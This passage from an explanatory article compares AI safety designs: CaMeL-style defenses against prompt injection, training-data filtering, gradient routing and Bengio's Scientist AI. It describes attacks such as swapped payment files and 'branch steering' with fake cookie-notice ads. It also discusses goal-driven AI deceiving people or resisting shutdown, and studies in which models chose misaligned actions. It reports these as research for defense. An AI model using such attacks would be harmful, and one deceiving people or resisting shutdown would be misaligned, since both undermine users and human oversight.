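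Programmers can make exceptions with the keyword `endorse`, which declares an untrusted value trustworthy. Like `unsafe` in Rust, it marks the places a reviewer should examine first. A privileged model may also use the keyword, but only while writing the program, before any hostile text could reach it.

With GPT-5.2, an agent written in LLMbda solved 36 of the 48 banking runs, about as many as CaMeL solved without its rules. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the origin of the data can't distinguish a legitimate payment from a fraudulent one when both come from the same file, so without `endorse` the agent would refuse both.

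### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies a tool's rule only when the program tries to call that tool. Suppose a security team requires approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the privileged model omits the approval step from the program, the agent may spend a long time analyzing an alert and then fail at the last step.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs, much as Rust's compiler does. It maps the states the program can pass through and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program. The rules can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's rules can't easily express this because they apply to one tool call at a time.

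The check is conservative. It can't determine how often a loop will run, so it covers every possibility and may reject a safe program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still have to be checked while the program runs.

### Agents that use a screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. A rule about sending email is easy to state, but a rule about clicking is harder, because a click at a certain position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The privileged model also has to write its whole program without seeing the screen.

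In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for many situations in advance. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in programs for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

The guarantee also protects less here, because an attacker can exploit the program's branches. Many web pages open with a cookie notice, so the program usually has a branch that finds the notice and clicks on it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. If the quarantined model mistakes the advertisement for a notice, the program clicks on it and opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They propose checks, such as using a second model to confirm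 what is on the screen, which make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

### Deployment in 2026

Microsoft has released a related design called FIDES, which the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May as an experimental option in Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trustworthy and how secret it is. The main model chooses each action as it goes, instead of writing a complete program first. By default, it sees only a placeholder for untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text.

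The labels can also prevent leaks that no attacker caused. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Priya's email is labeled for Alex and Priya, and Marco's for Alex and Marco. Only Alex may read both, so anything the agent writes after reading them is labeled for him alone, and the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

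A weakness of FIDES is that it treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool, whereas Rust applies its full checks by default. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse FIDES's default. It has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but acknowledges that this doesn't yet cover all tools.

Google's Chrome uses a looser version of the idea, which Google says CaMeL partly inspired. The model that plans the browser's actions still reads web pages, but a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action. According to Google, the critic receives only a description of the action and can veto it. This makes it harder for hostile text to reach the critic, but the critic can still misjudge an action, so Chrome has no guarantee like CaMeL's.

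### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can also try to remove a capability instead of restricting actions. If a model never learned a method and can't work it out, it can't explain the method, however someone phrases the request. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from a model's training data.

The main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can retrain it to comply. Earlier safeguards rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of retraining, each of which adjusts the model slightly.

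The filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. Documents with few or no matches went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to recognize hazardous biology. Because the classifier processed only a fraction of the text, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards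 added after training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as a scientific paper someone pasted in or results from a connected search engine. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for this, but nobody can control the prompts of a model that people have downloaded. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know which documents to look for.

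The evidence is good for models of this size, but not proof. Leading models are much larger, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. A large model might learn a great deal from a few documents that slip past the filter, even if a small model would learn nothing from them. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Removing a dangerous subject from a model's training data requires separating it from the rest of the data. This is feasible for biological weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is specialized. It would be much harder for deception, since novels, news reports and history books are full of people deceiving each other. A model trained without any such texts would understand people poorly. Even a model that knows nothing about pathogens can still be misaligned, although it can do less harm with them.

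### Removing stories about misaligned AI

More recent work applies filtering to misalignment itself. Training data contain many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive or attack people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of such text.

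Adding invented documents about misaligned AI to the training data made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Filtering out text about AI also reduced it, but by less. The differences shrank after the usual fine-tuning but did not disappear.

These results suggest that developers should pay attention to the text about AI that they train their models on. They don't amount to defense by construction, because 9% is far from zero and the models only answered questions about what they would do. A model can also learn harmful behavior that its training text never describes, for instance if its training rewards cheating on a test.

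### Gradient routing

A training-data filter has to classify every document correctly, and developers may not want to lose the knowledge altogether. For example, a hospital's researchers might need a model that understands dangerous viruses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that confines a capability to parts of the network that developers can delete.

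During training, the computer calculates for each example how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that example better. The list of these changes is called the gradient. Normally every example can change every parameter. With gradient routing, developers choose a group of parameters for a topic such as virology and let examples labeled as virology change only that group. After training, they set those parameters to zero. The rest of the network has never learned directly from the labeled examples, so most of the model's knowledge of virology should disappear.

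The method can tolerate some labeling mistakes. Once the chosen group has begun to specialize in virology, the model tends to use it for unlabeled virology texts too, and much of what the model learns from those texts ends up there. With a filter, any document it misses trains the whole model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tested a refined version by removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Retraining the model to recover the biology took seven times as many steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

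Developers could keep the complete model for approved users and publish the reduced one. The separate parameters would then be a marked exception, a little like an unsafe block in Rust. One weakness of the comparison is that a programmer can see exactly where an unsafe block begins and ends, while developers can only test how much virology remains in the other parameters. The experiments so far have used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

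### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants to build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not try to bring anything about. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

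The system would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference engine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The probability of an answer is an average over the theories, in which each counts according to how well the data support it:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose someone asks whether a proposed experiment will cause an explosion. Under one theory, which has a 70% probability of being correct, the risk is 1%. Under another, which has a 30% probability, the risk is 40%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1% and leave out that the other theory implies a much higher risk.

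Real questions have far too many possible theories to list, so the plan is to train neural networks to pick theories roughly in proportion to their probability, possibly with a method called GFlowNets, as Dung and Mai explain. This would require training the system from scratch in a different way from current models.

### Why a predictor might be safe

Bengio and colleagues observe that deception and the pursuit of power are useful for almost any goal. A system with the goal of finishing a task, even a harmless one, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, a reason that a system without any goal would not have.

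Current models can acquire goals by learning to imitate text by people, who have goals, and from developers rewarding them for achieving results. Scientist AI would avoid both. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it and look for an explanation, rather than learn to imitate the writer. If a politician says that a bridge is safe, the explanation might be that the bridge is safe or that the politician wants votes.

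The formula also makes it hard for the system to pursue hidden aims, because each question has exactly one correct answer once the data, the theories and their initial probabilities are fixed. A system that skewed its answers to influence people would give wrong probabilities, which better training should correct. More computing power should therefore make the system safer as well as more accurate, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

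One proposed use is as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This resembles the gatekeepers of guaranteed safe AI, but it uses a learned world model and relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A predictor can easily become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that queries the predictor for the command most likely to make a company profitable, runs that command, and repeats the process. The combined system pursues a goal even though neither the predictor nor the program has one by itself. Unlike Rust's checks, the safety argument for the predictor doesn't extend to the software that people build around it.

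Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true. The formula then no longer gives a single answer, and training that rewards accuracy could favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict. The designers could ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, or train it only on past events. Both would reduce the problem, but people will still act on the answers they receive.

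A third difficulty, and the hardest to answer, is that a real neural network would only approximate the formula. The argument about a single correct answer applies to the ideal system, but the actual one could be wrong in ways nobody notices. The design's safety depends on training producing a pure predictor, and developers cannot confirm this because they have no reliable test yet for whether a network has goals.

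The guardrail still has the specification problem, because someone has to define harm. It would also have to predict the consequences of an action at least as well as the agent does. Otherwise, a capable agent could find a harmful plan that the guardrail rates as safe.

Companies may not want such a system anyway. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. They point out that nobody would accept a proposal to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, although it would prevent catastrophes. Scientist AI would require developers to give up less, but much of the demand is for agents that complete tasks. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail would lower the safety tax, because companies could keep their agents and add only the extra check.

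The results so far are mainly theoretical. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues considered a guardrail that estimates risk using the most alarming theory the data still support. They proved that its estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk under certain conditions, including that the correct theory is among those the system considers. They tested the idea in a simple simulated game, where all the theories are easy to list. Nobody seems to have published a Scientist AI close to the scale of today's leading models. Dung and Mai think it will take substantial experimental work to find out whether the design can be combined with current training methods.

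### The three designs compared

CaMeL meets the most conditions because it deals with the flow of data through ordinary software. Filtering and Scientist AI try to change a model's knowledge or goals, and developers can test these but cannot yet verify them.

| Condition | CaMeL | Data filtering and gradient routing | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition ignores intent | Yes: the origin of each value decides | Partly: the subject of a text decides, but people have to draw the line | No: nobody has a reliable test for goals |
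| Checks on parts add up | Within one agent, apart from holes in the tracking; between agents only with the 2026 fix | No: harmless documents may together reveal something dangerous | No: a predictor in a loop can act as an agent |
| Refusing good cases is tolerable | Partly: many tasks fail or need approval | Yes in tests: little loss of other abilities | Unknown: depends on how cautious the guardrail is |
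| Failure becomes a stop | Yes, where a rule covers the action | No: missed knowledge stays in the model unnoticed | Only as a guardrail, and only if its estimate is right |
| Marked exceptions | Yes: user approvals, or `endorse` in LLMbda | Filtering no; gradient routing partly, as removable parameters | No |
| Partial adoption helps | Yes: one agent at a time | Yes: one subject at a time, but other models may have the knowledge | As a guardrail, yes |
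| Countable failures | Yes for known attacks | Partly: test questions measure the remaining knowledge | Wrong predictions yes, hidden goals no |
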